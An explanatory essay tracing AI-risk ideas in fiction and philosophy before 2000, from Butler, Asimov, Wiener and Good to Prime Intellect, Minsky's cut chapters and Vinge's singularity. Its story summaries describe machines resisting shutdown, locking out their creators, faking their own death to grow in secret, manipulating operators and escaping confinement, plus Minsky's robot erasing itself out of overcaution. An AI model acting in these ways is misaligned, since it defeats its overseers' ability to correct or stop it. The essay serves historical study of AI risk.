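# AI risk in science fiction and academic philosophy before 2000, and why systematic attention came late

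## What had been said about dangerous machines before 1980?

AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) causes a catastrophe for humanity, especially by escaping human control or displacing people. People worried about this before computers existed, and by 1980 novelists, mathematicians and a few other scientists had written about machines that reproduce, obey too literally, redesign themselves or cannot be switched off.

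Systematic technical attention means continuing research by people who build on each other's results, with places to publish, funding, and students to carry on the work. It hardly existed in 1980 or for the next twenty years, and a single sharp essay and many novels do not amount to it. Burden (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, dates the start of formal work to the 2000s and calls most of the earlier thinking extremely speculative. Historians and participants have since offered several explanations of why the research came so long after the ideas, all of which depend on what a reader in 1980 could already have known.

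### Machines that replace us

In 1863 Samuel Butler, a young English sheep farmer in New Zealand, sent a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines* to a Christchurch newspaper. In it he applied the reasoning of Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, published four years earlier, to engines and clocks. Butler argued that machines had developed far faster than any animal or plant, and that usefulness to people did for them what natural selection does for living things. He concluded that we are building our own successors, and that humans will one day be to machines what horses and dogs are to us.

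Butler expected the machines to treat people well, much as a farmer looks after his sheep, because they would need people to feed them, repair them and make new ones. That protection would last only until machines could reproduce without help, and Butler thought people might well bring this about themselves because it was in their interest. In the letter, humans lose their position gradually, through many sensible purchases, without any machine plotting against them. Butler wanted every machine destroyed at once, and added that if this had become impossible, human servitude had already begun.

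It is hard to say how seriously Butler meant it. The same letter has a footnote on the vestigial organs of the tobacco pipe and a joke about the courtship of steam engines. According to the book chapter *Babbage Meets Darwin*, commentators disagree about whether he wanted to support Darwin's theory or criticise it. Butler also kept changing his mind. In 1865 he described machines as extra limbs that improve the human race, and in the novel *Erewhon* (1872) as parasites that live off human greed while the human body wastes away from lack of use.

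*Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018) surveyed writing on self-reproducing machines from Butler to the 1950s and found that its most prominent theme was takeover by intelligent machines. Most of the writers thought the process was inevitable. The Czech writer Karel Čapek gave more thought than the others to stopping it. In his play *R.U.R.* (1920), which gave English the word "robot", a factory makes artificial workers from biochemical material. They have no feelings and cannot reproduce, and nobody can make more of them without a formula that the managers keep in a safe. But one of the factory's own scientists experiments with giving robots pain and irritability, and they come to despise their masters and revolt. The besieged humans have only the formula to bargain with, and by the end a single human is left alive.

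Not everyone objected to the prospect of machines replacing humans. In John W. Campbell's story "The Last Evolution" (1932), the last two people on Earth, under attack from another solar system, console themselves that the machines will go on as the children of men. This is an early form of the successor view, which holds that replacement is acceptable because the machines would be our descendants. Some AI researchers later defended this view.

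Alan Turing, the British mathematician who laid much of the groundwork for computing, raised the idea of a machine takeover outside fiction in a 1951 talk. He said that once machines had begun to think, they would soon outstrip our feeble powers, and that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control" (quoted in Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). He pointed his audience to *Erewhon*. Scholars still dispute how far he was teasing intellectuals who thought themselves irreplaceable.

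### Machines that obey us

In Jack Williamson's novelette "With Folded Hands" (1947), machines follow a directive "to serve and obey and guard men from harm". They follow it so thoroughly that they interfere in every part of life, because every part has its dangers, and they lobotomise the people who resist. The machines never revolt, and making them more loyal would only make things worse, because the problem is goal misinterpretation, in which a machine carries out its instructions in a way its makers did not want.

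By then Isaac Asimov had begun publishing stories about robots with built-in rules. Under his Three Laws of Robotics, a robot must not harm people or, by doing nothing, let them come to harm; it must obey people, unless that would break the first law; and it must protect itself, unless that would break either of the others. In the stories, collected in *I, Robot* (1950), the Laws mostly cause trouble, though readers often remember them as a safety proposal. In "Runaround", a robot on Mercury receives a casual order to fetch selenium from a dangerous spot. The weak order and the robot's unusually strong urge to protect itself cancel out at a certain distance, so it runs in circles there while the men who need the selenium run out of time. In "Liar!", a mind-reading robot tells people whatever they want to hear, because disappointing them would also harm them. In "The Evitable Conflict", the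 machines that manage the world economy extend the First Law from individuals to humanity as a whole and quietly push aside the men who oppose them. The ending is similar to Williamson's, except that Asimov's heroine approves of what the machines do.

This offers very little as engineering. Asimov's robots somehow understand the word "harm", so the stories barely address the hard question of how to get such a rule into a machine. They do illustrate well that a short list of sound rules can still produce behaviour nobody intended.

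Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, put a similar worry to scientists with no robots in it. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, began with a common reassurance: nothing comes out of a machine that people have not put in, so people can always step in and change its course. He rejected the whole of it. A checkers program of the day adjusted its own playing strategy in the light of past games, and after ten to twenty hours of practice it could beat the man who had programmed it. (That man, Arthur Samuel of IBM, published a reply the same year.)

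Wiener thought the danger lay in speed. People can correct a machine only if they learn in time what it is doing, and a fast machine may finish the job before anyone understands how it is going about it. One of his examples is a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Another is a learning machine that decides when to push the button in a nuclear war. Nobody can train it on real wars, because fighting enough of them would probably wipe out humanity. It must train on war games, and if the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may choose a strategy that wins under those rules but destroys the country.

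Wiener compared this to W. W. Jacobs's tale "The Monkey's Paw", in which a father wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. He wrote that if a machine acts too fast for us to interfere, we had better be sure its purpose is the one we really desire and "not merely a colorful imitation of it". This argument does not depend on machines being cleverer than people, and Wiener expected the brain to stay ahead at some level for a long time. He discussed cleverer machines mainly through an analogy with slavery, arguing that slaveholders want slaves who are both intelligent and subservient, but that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. He did not say how to check that a purpose was the right one.

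### Good's intelligence explosion

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had broken German codes with Turing during the war, described how machines might get so far ahead. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture at IBM, Good (1959) imagined a machine, costing perhaps $100 million, that could design a better one. An "explosion" would follow, ending in utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled things. He said the important point was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

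His best-known version came six years later. He called the machine "ultraintelligent", where later writers say "superintelligence". The argument of Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, runs as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass anyone at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
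3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design machines better than any that people can design.
4. An "intelligence explosion" would then follow and leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first such machine is therefore the last invention that people need to make, so long as it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The argument depends most on its fourth step. Even if a machine can design a better one, the improvement might be small or slow, and each further improvement might be harder to find than the one before. Good called the explosion unquestionable but gave no rate for it. In 1962, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, he had allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but thought it "odds on" that there was none. His reasons were largely guesses about cost. He thought that anyone who could build a machine with the latent intelligence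 of a small lizard could build one with that of a baby at many times the expense, and one with that of a baby Newton for a small percentage more. By 1965 he was suggesting that ultraintelligence would cost about twice as much as ordinary human intelligence.

The fifth step is also odd because it relies on the machine's docility to find out how to keep the machine docile. Later quotations often stop just before this proviso, and they seldom include the paper's opening sentence, in which Good says that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good wanted the machine built and put its value at a "megakeynes", a million times the worth of the economist John Maynard Keynes to the world, but he added that it was uncertain whether this value would be positive or negative.

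Good's IBM lecture contains some of the most practical reasoning. He suspected that no mechanical brain would be of much use until it came near a critical size, in which case people would go very quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many exceedingly good ones. He therefore thought it especially important to simulate intelligence on ordinary computers, because that would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt. Few other passages from these decades base research priorities on the danger.

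Good expected such a machine within a few decades. In 1962 he guessed it would arrive in 1978, and in 1965 he thought an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not before the end of the century. Yet he wrote little about control beyond that one proviso in a long paper about neural circuits, memory and meaning.

### Why not switch it off?

The obvious answer to a dangerous machine is to cut its power. In another 1951 broadcast, Turing said that even if people could keep the machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, they ought to feel humbled. Wiener objected that people might not know in time that they needed to turn a machine off.

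In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) thought people might fail to control an ultraintelligent machine even with plenty of time. His machine first recommends that its operators be well paid, and it picks older men who do not worry about losing their jobs. Later it replaces them with robots. It has its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed. Before the imprisonments, it does little except give advice that people accept. Good concluded that we must watch the machine's "motivation", as we should with politicians, but he did not explain how to observe it.

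In two novels of the period, people fail to switch off a dangerous machine. Good had imagined in 1962 that an American and a Russian machine might meet and decide to merge, opening a route to world government. In D. F. Jones's *Colossus* (1966), the defence computers of the two superpowers do link up, and they use the missiles they control to impose such a government. The Americans have deliberately put their machine beyond anyone's reach, for deterrence, so they cannot switch it off. Thomas J. Ryan's *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977) follows a program that learns to break into computers and spread through them. It finds ways to raise its own intelligence, gathers resources, and then fakes its own death, so that people believe they have already switched it off and it can grow in secret.

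### Old texts and modern labels

Muehlhauser lists Ryan's novel under "convergent instrumental goals" and "the treacherous turn", and Williamson's story under "perverse instantiation". These terms come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who was publishing them or preparing them for print when the list came out in 2012. Burden likewise treats Butler and Asimov as forerunners of the "alignment problem", the problem of getting an AI system to act on the values of some person or group. Such labels help modern readers find an idea, but they also make the old texts seem more precise than they were. Ryan's plot required a program that survived, but he did not claim that machines with almost any goal will tend to protect themselves, which is what "convergent instrumental goals" means.

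A list of precursors also picks out the writing that anticipated later ideas and omits everything else written about computers. One reader told Muehlhauser that his set was cherry-picked. Muehlhauser asked for criticism of these ideas from before 1993 and was told that nobody bothers to refute an idea before it is popular. That reply is fair, and it suggests how small the audience for these ideas was.

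So it matters who is telling the history. Muehlhauser was running the Singularity Institute, an organisation devoted to AI risk, when he compiled his timeline, and Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Because both took part in the events they describe, they know a good deal about who read whom, but they also have reason to see the past as leading up to their own questions. Powell, Garvey, Haigh and Taillandier are academic historians or scholars of science and technology who study the field rather than take part in it.

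Some of the early writers were linked. Turing and Wiener both cite Butler, and Good had worked with Turing. But when Good gave references for the intelligence explosion in 1962, he cited his own 1951 remark and IBM lecture. In 1965 he found it curious that people so seldom made the point outside science fiction.

To change this, Good proposed in the 1970 paper that someone start an association to consider the dangers of ultraintelligent machines. He argued that even if the chance of getting one soon was small, the repercussions would be so enormous that it was not too early to begin, and he hoped to see the implications and safeguards "thoroughly discussed" by 1980. AI researchers discussed the danger at a meeting at Serbelloni, Italy, in 1972, but nobody had started the association by 1980. Good was still writing about how to make a machine ethical in 1982. Apparently nobody cited the 1970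 paper for its discussion of superintelligence until 2012.

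## What dangers did the science fiction of the 1980s and 1990s describe?

Good's association never formed, and through the 1980s and 1990s people who wondered what a dangerous machine might do had mostly novels and films to consult. A fictional machine may be dangerous because of what its makers built it to do, or only because the author needed a villain. To tell which, it helps to know the machine's goal, why its makers cannot stop it, and how much of the danger would remain without convenient plotting.

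### Asimov's robots add a law

In Isaac Asimov's *Robots and Empire* (1985), the robots Daneel and Giskard find a gap in the Three Laws. The First Law makes a robot protect the person in front of it even if everyone else dies. Daneel therefore derives a higher rule, the Zeroth Law, under which a robot must not injure humanity or, by doing nothing, let humanity come to harm. This rule overrides the older laws, so a robot may hurt a person for the good of the species. The robots infer it from the laws they already have, without a programmer installing it, and they also decide when it applies.

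Roger Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, treated the stories as a design thought experiment for working engineers and found the new law far harder to apply than the old ones. A roboticist in the novel asks, "What is your 'humanity' but an abstraction?" Nobody can point to injured humanity the way they can point to an injured person. Giskard, who is telepathic, answers that he can sense the hum of all human minds together. Clarke suspected that robots that learn to reason about abstractions will also get good at sophistry.

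At the end of the novel, Giskard has to apply the Zeroth Law. Two men have set out to make the Earth's crust radioactive. He could stop them, but he lets a slow version of the plan go ahead, lasting about a century and a half, because he expects it to drive people off the Earth and into the galaxy, where he thinks humanity will do better. Billions of people will lose their home because of a forecast that Giskard cannot be sure of, and his doubt destroys his brain. The people of Earth get no say, since they do not know what he is. Clarke points out that the Zeroth and First Laws would also let such a robot make people forget its powers, for their own protection.

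Asimov included the radioactivity to connect his robot novels to *Pebble in the Sky* (1950), in which the Earth is already radioactive. Ansible's *Dangerous Thoughts*, a comic essay about the robots, calls the mechanism unlikely, but the robots' reasoning does not depend on it. Any robot that ranks humanity above individual people and trusts its own predictions can justify almost any harm to those people. Asimov seems to have been on the robots' side, and in later novels Daneel continues to guide humanity in secret for thousands of years. Clarke was gloomier, concluding that the stories together refute Asimov's original hope that a set of rules could keep robots reliably in check.

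The same novel describes an easier way around the First Law. On the planet Solaria, the builders have taught their robots that a human being is someone with a Solarian accent, so the robots attack visitors without breaking any rule. As Clarke observed, whoever writes the definition of "human" can manipulate what the robots do.

### A machine that keeps the rule

In *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, Roger Williams imagined what would follow if a machine with almost unlimited power were given the Three Laws. He finished the novel in 1994 and showed it to a few friends, but according to an encyclopedia entry on the book, it wasn't released to the public until 2002, when it appeared online. It is therefore good evidence of what someone could imagine in 1994, but not of what people were reading then.

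A programmer called Lawrence builds the machine, Prime Intellect. To keep the military from turning it into a weapon, he works the Three Laws so deeply into its memory that removing them would probably also wreck its ability to speak or reason. When his corporate backers threaten to close the project, Prime Intellect looks for a discovery that might satisfy them and finds a way to move and alter matter at a distance using its own experimental chips. It then explores the neighbourhood and, in a nearby hospital, finds a 106-year-old woman whose heart has just stopped after a morphine overdose.

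Nearly everything after this follows from the First Law, which forbids Prime Intellect to let her die through inaction. It restarts her heart and removes the morphine molecule by molecule, then removes the tumours she already had. It cannot keep her alive and study medicine at the same time, so it needs more computing power, and it realises that it could serve the Laws better by improving itself. Good's intelligence explosion happens here as a step in caring for a patient. About twenty minutes later, Prime Intellect has a new block of hardware nearly ten times as powerful as the original. It reads a medical encyclopedia and learns that the woman's underlying problem is old age, which will kill everyone else too unless something prevents it.

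Lawrence tries to add three prohibitions to Prime Intellect. It accepts that it must not alter people without their permission and that it must not read their minds. It rejects the third, a ban on using technology to change people's surroundings without their permission, because the ban conflicts with the rescue it has already begun. Soon it locks him out of its controls. A government official orders a nuclear strike, but by then Prime Intellect has replaced every radioactive atom on the planet with a harmless one.

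The worst result comes later, and Lawrence describes it only in conversation. Prime Intellect has by now moved everyone into a simulated world where nobody can stay dead. There had also been some four hundred other worlds with life on them. What happened to those depends on the machine's decision rule, which Williams spells out. For each Law it calculates a ratio:

action potential = impact of acting ÷ impact of not acting

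When the ratio falls below one, the machine has to act.

Lawrence had defined "human" in a way that left out animals and aliens, so under the First Law, shutting down the alien worlds harms nobody, and the top of the ratio is zero. If the machine leaves them alone, there is a very small chance that the aliens will one day do to humans what Prime Intellect can do to them. That harm would be enormous, so the bottom of the ratio is greater than zero. The ratio is therefore zero, and Prime Intellect has to shut the aliens down. Lawrence says that they are only inactive, but Caroline, the former patient, who is now young again and furious, says that they are dead. The machine has followed its rule exactly. Lawrence protests but can't stop it, because his orders fall under the Second Law and the First Law takes priority.

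The word "human" is also hard to apply to people who ask Prime Intellect to stimulate the pleasure centres of their brains and never do anything else again. Prime Intellect has no fixed test. In practice it counts as human whatever gives it things to do under the Laws. Caroline points out that this is circular and uses the weakness to argue that people with nothing left to strive for have stopped being human, so the machine has destroyed more people than it saved. She watches the ratio for undoing the whole change fall from 4.6 to 1.12. Lawrence pushes it down to 0.999, and the system breaks down.

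It takes no strange physics to get from "let nobody come to harm" to "I need more power". A weaker machine with the same rule would have the same reason to grow, but would lack the means. Other parts of the story are convenient for the plot. The machine's powers are invented, and Williams concedes in *Technical Background* that he had to assume a universe that would permit them. The dying woman down the road is a coincidence, though Lawrence remarks that some other sick person would have done as well. Lawrence also has a chance to trip the circuit breakers in the first few minutes, and he thinks it might work, but he cannot bring himself to kill what he has made.

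In a later commentary, *Prime Intellect and the Singularity*, Williams blamed the machine's design. He argued that the Three Laws do not separate short-term instructions from ultimate goals, and that Lawrence's real failure was to build a machine that prevents him from fixing its flaws. Williams was drawing on theories he encountered after writing the book, but the machine already locks Lawrence out in the 1994 text.

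### Escaping from limits

Lawrence never tried confinement, which means keeping a machine safe by limiting its contact with the outside world. Other writers of the period were more interested in machines that someone had tried to limit or had forgotten.

The mathematician Vernor Vinge, who taught computer science in San Diego, wrote about a forgotten program in the novella *True Names* (1981). Hackers meet under aliases in a shared virtual world. They guard their real names, as sorcerers in old tales did, because an enemy who learns one can destroy or enslave its owner. Federal agents learn the real name of a hacker called Mr. Slippery and force him to investigate the Mailman, a newcomer who recruits hackers with promises of power, seems to be taking over governments, and answers messages only after long delays.

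The Mailman turns out to be a security program. Years earlier, the US National Security Agency had tried to build software that would live inside large computer systems, protect them, and gradually grow in power and awareness without supervision. The managers cancelled the project, but somebody apparently left a copy running. The Mailman answers slowly because it needs more computing time to pass for a person than a live conversation allows. Its goals are roughly the ones its makers intended, but they cannot stop it because they do not know it exists.

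In the climax, Mr. Slippery and an ally seize so much of the world's computing power that they briefly become superhuman themselves, a plot device that lets the humans fight on equal terms. The origin story is less contrived. It requires only a program designed to survive unattended and a careless research group, and nobody has to decide to build or release anything dangerous.

William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984) has an agency whose job is to keep AI within limits, which is rare in fiction. The Turing police, named after Alan Turing, register intelligent machines and destroy any that begin making themselves smarter, using hardware wired into every machine. Wintermute, an AI belonging to a rich, decaying family, wants to merge with a second AI called Neuromancer, which would free them both. One of the owners built this drive into Wintermute, which cannot explain it. Wintermute also cannot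 remove its own restraints, because someone has to speak a password that it is unable to learn.

In William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984), the AI Wintermute uses people to escape the limits placed on it. It gives a broken soldier a new personality and has him lead a team, and it recruits a hacker named Case, who has sacs of poison planted in his blood to make sure he finishes on time. When Turing agents arrest Case, Wintermute kills them with the machinery around them. The heist plot needs a crew, but the weakness Gibson found in the limits is a general one, because the people who maintain them can be bribed or threatened. Good's machine of 1970 had got its way by choosing its own operators, and Wintermute does much the same thing faster and more violently. Oddly, no catastrophe follows. After Wintermute merges with another AI, the combined machine tells Case that things are much as they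 were, and that it has found another of its kind near Alpha Centauri to talk to.

Vinge returned to the subject in *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), in which a research expedition opens an ancient archive on the edge of the galaxy. The researchers build a network to run the recipes they find there, and one of the recipes is a superintelligence, later known as the Blight. According to Surf Wiki, an online encyclopedia, it gradually compromises the laboratory. It controls the laboratory before anyone understands what they are running. It then takes over whole civilisations and their people's minds, and its ultimate goal is never clear.

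Vinge also invented a physics that limits intelligence by location. Near the centre of the galaxy, nothing can think. Further out is a slow zone, where nothing travels faster than light, and beyond that is a region of advanced civilisations. Superintelligent "Powers" live only at the outer edge, so people of ordinary intelligence can share the galaxy with them and survive. The novel ends when a countermeasure from the archive pushes the slow zone outward over the Blight. According to a summary by the reference publisher EBSCO, the galaxy survives, but a large part of its high civilisation is set back. The characters would have had no chance without the zones, but the researchers' original mistake, running code they did not understand, could happen without them.

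### Machines that attack

The best-known dangerous machine of the period is Skynet, in James Cameron's film *The Terminator* (1984). A soldier from the future explains that the United States built Skynet to run its defences. Skynet came to regard all people, including Americans, as a threat, and decided in a microsecond to exterminate them. In the sequel, *Terminator 2* (1991), Skynet attacks because its operators panic at how fast it learns and try to turn it off. It launches missiles at Russia because it knows that the Russian counterattack will kill its enemies in the United States.

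Much of *The Terminator* repeats *Colossus*: a defence computer controls the missiles, and nobody can safely switch it off. That danger follows from the premises, as it did in 1966, but the extermination of humanity doesn't. A machine that only wanted to stay on could threaten people with the missiles, as Colossus does, and keep them alive to maintain the power stations. Cameron also doesn't explain why Skynet objects to being switched off. The time travel and the assassins in human form are there to set up a chase. When a reader proposed the film for the timeline in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, another doubted that it had introduced any important new idea, and it stayed off the list.

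In *The Matrix* (1999), by the Wachowskis, machines have won a war against humans, who blackened the sky during it to cut the machines off from sunlight. The machines now grow people in pods and draw power from their bodies, while keeping their minds occupied with a simulation of the year 1999. Hardly anyone knows enough to resist. A war over a resource that both sides need is a reasonable premise, and it does not require the machines to hate anybody. Using people as batteries makes no sense, though, because a body gives out less energy than the food that keeps it alive. The machines would do better to burn the food, but the plot needs living prisoners so that some of them can wake up.

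Williams's characters also live in a simulation, but because a machine was looking after them. The two stories show that the situation people end up in is a poor guide to a machine's motives.

Hostile machines became much more famous than obedient ones. World Literature Today's *Science Fiction Tried to Warn Us about AI. Or Did It?* (2023) suggests that this is because stories need conflict and a rebel is an attractive character. If that is right, the number of robot rebellions on screen is a poor guide to how likely a rebellion is, and films were likely to pass over a machine like Prime Intellect, which never stops trying to help.

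### Machines that leave us alone, and machines that look after us

The Polish novelist Stanisław Lem thought that a superior machine might have no interest in conquering anyone. In *Golem XIV*, published in English in 1984, the Pentagon spends enormous sums on a series of ever more intelligent computer strategists, and the best of them lose interest in strategy. Golem XIV prefers philosophy, so the army gives up on it. It ends up at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where it lectures scientists about how little humans matter in the history of life. Eventually it stops talking to people.

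The Pentagon loses all control of Lem's Golem and wastes a great deal of money, but the rest of the world suffers little harm. Lem assumes that a sufficiently intelligent mind will free itself from the purposes its makers gave it. Williams assumes the opposite, since Prime Intellect outthinks everyone alive but still has to obey the Laws. Neither describes how such a mind is built in enough detail to settle the matter. Lem also makes indifference look safer than it is. Golem needs nothing that people have, but an equally indifferent machine that needed their land or electricity would have no reason not to take it.

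Iain M. Banks, a Scottish novelist, began publishing his Culture novels in 1987 with *Consider Phlebas*. The Culture is a rich interstellar society run by machines called Minds, which are far more intelligent than the people living in their ships and habitats. These people live for centuries, don't need to work, and may leave if they like. The Minds seem to enjoy having them around. Banks gave the case against the Culture to the hero of the first novel, who fights for its enemies because he would rather side with biological life, even when it behaves badly, than live under machines.

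Banks acknowledged that the arrangement involved deceit. In *The Player of Games* (1988) the Culture's machines blackmail a man into a mission and use him to bring down an empire, and in *Excession* (1996) a group of Minds conspires to provoke a war. The main restraint on a Mind is the opinion of other Minds. Banks explained their kindness in a 1994 essay, "A Few Notes on the Culture", where he said that other machines design them, within broad limits, to want to live, to experience and to understand. This leaves the first generation unexplained, because people must once have designed a Mind, or the ancestor of one, and got it right. The novels assume that success and show what its results might be like.

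### *The Turing Option* and its missing chapters

Marvin Minsky, a leading AI researcher and former director of MIT's AI laboratory, wrote the 1992 novel *The Turing Option* with the science fiction author Harry Harrison. In the novel, Brian Delaney, a young genius, has just built a true machine intelligence when thieves steal his work, murder his colleagues and shoot him in the head. With a computer in his damaged brain, he rebuilds the machine, names it Sven, and goes after the thieves.

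The danger in the published novel comes from people who want to own AI. Sven, the AI, stays on the hero's side throughout, while Brian grows less human because of the computer in his head, as Kirkus Reviews (1992) noted. Thornburg (1995), in *Review of Harrison & Minsky*, complained that the novel neither justifies this contrast between man and machine nor explores the wider effects of AI on society. The Los Angeles Times review, *'The Turing Option'* (1992), expressed a similar regret and raised a concern about what would happen once many robots like Sven mixed with many people like Brian.

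Minsky (1992) also wrote two chapters that were left out of the book, and they are much more interesting about danger. In them the robot, called Robin, offers to play chess with Brian's friend Ben but keeps getting stuck, so a supervising part of its mind adds the goal of letting nothing interfere with the game. When Brian reaches for the off switch, Robin pushes him away and cuts his arm. It does this because it cannot play chess while switched off, not because it fears death or holds a grudge against Brian. This motive is missing from *Terminator 2*, and almost any task would give a robot the same reason to resist being switched off.

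Ben suggests Asimov's First Law, and Brian installs a censor that blocks harmful actions. Robin wants to protect its switch with a high-voltage wire, but the censor blocks this. Robin therefore welds a metal plate over the switch first, and the censor no longer classifies the wiring as dangerous. Brian improves the censor so that it also anticipates accidents. Robin then blunts every tool in the laboratory, cuts the cables into short pieces and welds everything movable into a single lump, in case somebody uses it as a club. When Brian extends the rule to psychological harm, Robin refuses to report a discovery because it might disappoint the listener, and deletes the file. It then erases itself completely because it cannot prove that its other files are harmless. Brian concludes that "simple commandments just don't work, once machines become as smart as this."

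Brian gives up on rules and copies the instincts from his own brain, without understanding how they work. Robin becomes stable and even considerate. Brian then lets it improve itself. Within days he understands perhaps ten percent of its programs, and Robin freezes. It has realised that learning might change its goals and make what it now thinks good seem bad, so it has moved the goals into memory that nothing can alter. Brian's last remedy is an artificial conscience, loosely based on Sigmund Freud's ideas, with the values again copied from his own brain. The second chapter ends as Robin prepares to install it, so readers never learn whether it works.

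Almost everything that goes wrong in the story follows from its premises. Minsky makes the faults easier to handle, mainly by having them appear one at a time, in a laboratory, while the robot is still weak enough for Brian to switch off. For most of the story, Brian can also read the reason for each fault on a screen.

### New ideas, and what the stories left out

The period added less to the earlier work of Williamson, Jones and Ryan than its fame suggests. Skynet is close to Colossus, and Clarke traces the Zeroth Law to a 1950 story. Gibson did add a police force for AI and a machine that easily got around it by hiring people, and Vinge added dangerous programs that nobody meant to run. Williams and Minsky thought hardest about goals. Lawrence's safeguard against tampering, in Williams's story, also prevents him from correcting his mistake, while Minsky's Robin resists both its maker's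 interference and its own education. But Williams's story was not published until 2002, and Minsky's is two chapters cut from a thriller, so readers in the 1990s had little chance of finding either in a bookshop.

Hardly anyone described how a programmer would write a goal into a real machine and check that it was the right one. Asimov's robots have the Laws in their "positronic" brains, and Clarke remarks that this is sufficient for a fiction writer. An engineer would have to make sure that every robot had the Laws and that nobody had altered them. Lawrence gives his prohibitions in English, though he knows that what his words mean to the machine depends entirely on its other associations.

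Testing gets even less attention. Prime Intellect goes through only one test of the First Law, which military men secretly arrange by having a gunman fire during a television show. Afterwards the machine refuses to let Lawrence appear in public, although he orders it to. It has never overruled him before, but he is proud of the refusal and later counts the Laws as verified. The test shows only that the machine will protect one man from one gunman, at a time when the most it can do is refuse to go on television. It doesn't show what the machine would do with four hundred inhabited worlds.

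Minsky's two chapters are the exception, since they consist almost entirely of attempts to give a machine a goal, followed by tests that go wrong. Harrison and the publisher's editor cut them because they slowed the story. Minsky firmly opposed the cut at the time but later decided that Harrison and the editor were "thoroughly right". *A 'techno-thriller' written in collaboration with artificial intelligence* quotes a review by Clive Davidson, who found the making of the robot's mind "too glib to be quite credible" and attributed this to the cut.

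## How did Vernor Vinge's singularity argument work, and who took it up?

Vernor Vinge, the San Diego mathematician who wrote *True Names*, also set out the danger in a nonfiction argument. In 1993 he told a NASA symposium that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He called this the singularity, the point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes the future unpredictable to us. His keenest readers were the members of an internet mailing list, one of whom helped to found an institute to bring the singularity about.

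### A character nobody could write

Vinge first met the problem as a fiction writer. His story "Bookworm, Run!" (1966) is about a chimpanzee that scientists have made smarter by linking its brain to a computer. He then tried to write something like the obvious sequel, in which a human takes the chimpanzee's place. The magazine editor John W. Campbell, who had earlier written stories like "The Last Evolution", rejected it and told him that neither he nor anyone else could write it. An author can make a character think faster than he does, by spending a week on a remark that the character makes in a second, but he can't give the character ideas that he is unable to have himself.

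Vinge came to think that this was a problem for much more than one story. Some science fiction writers try to work out what technology will really do. If technology soon produces minds greater than the writer's, any realistic story set after that must include them. Vinge said these writers felt "an opaque wall across the future", and it was getting closer. They had once placed the unimaginable millions of years away, beyond the galactic empires, but now even a story about travel between the planets seemed to be set beyond the wall.

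Vinge first published the idea in January 1983, in an opinion column in the popular science magazine *Omni*. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists the column as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". In it he compared the singularity to a black hole, and wrote that an author who wanted to depict an intelligible world more than a century ahead would need a nuclear war in between to hold back progress.

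None of this is evidence about machines, since novelists fail to imagine many things. Vinge still had to show that superhuman minds were coming and would be dangerous.

### The steps of the 1993 paper

Vinge (1993) presented *The Coming Technological Singularity* at VISION-21, a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute at the end of March 1993. The paper began with four ways in which a superhuman intelligence might arise. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent. A large computer network and its users might "wake up" together. People might become so closely linked to computers that they count as superhuman, or biologists might find ways to improve the brain. Any one of these would be enough, so the argument could still hold if machines never became conscious.

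All but the biological route depend on better hardware, which had improved steadily for decades. Vinge based his forecast largely on that trend. He wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He gave specific years because AI enthusiasts had been predicting it within thirty years for the past thirty years.

Vinge knew that his forecast could fail. At a 1992 workshop held by Thinking Machines Corporation, which built supercomputers, a minority thought that the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Most participants expected that matching the brain would take another ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people assume, and that computers might therefore be ten billion times less powerful than the brain. If they were right, Vinge wrote,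 hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s because nobody could manage the complexity of designing it, and there would be a golden age of gadgets but also an end to progress.

Vinge next argued that machine intelligence could run away. He quoted Good's intelligence explosion but gave his own reason for it. Animals adapt only about as fast as natural selection works, he argued, because every trial has to happen in the real world. People can run trials in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. A machine that ran them much faster still would be as far beyond us as we are beyond the animals, and it could work on building a more intelligent machine. The change might surprise even the researchers, who might only have adjusted some settings on a model that had never done much before.

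Vinge concluded that our ways of predicting would fail, because they all assume that humans do the inventing. He chose the word "singularity" for this because mathematicians use it for a point where a formula breaks down. He found that the mathematician John von Neumann had already applied the word to human history in the 1950s, though von Neumann was apparently thinking of ordinary technical progress.

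Good had hoped for a machine docile enough to tell people how to control it. Vinge thought Good understood the runaway but did not pursue its most disturbing consequence, which was that such a machine would not be our tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits. Human extinction was one possible result, and Vinge thought it might not be the most frightening. He expected that superhuman minds running the world would still use minds of about our level as components. Some of these components might do nothing but process signals, and others might be quite human except for a single-minded devotion to their task that would put a person in a mental hospital.

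This is the least developed part of the paper. Wiener and Minsky had described how a machine could do harm by pursuing a purpose slightly different from the one its makers intended. Vinge reasons mostly from how people treat animals. That comparison shows that intelligence doesn't guarantee kindness, but animals did not design us, while people will have at least some say in the goals of the first such machine.

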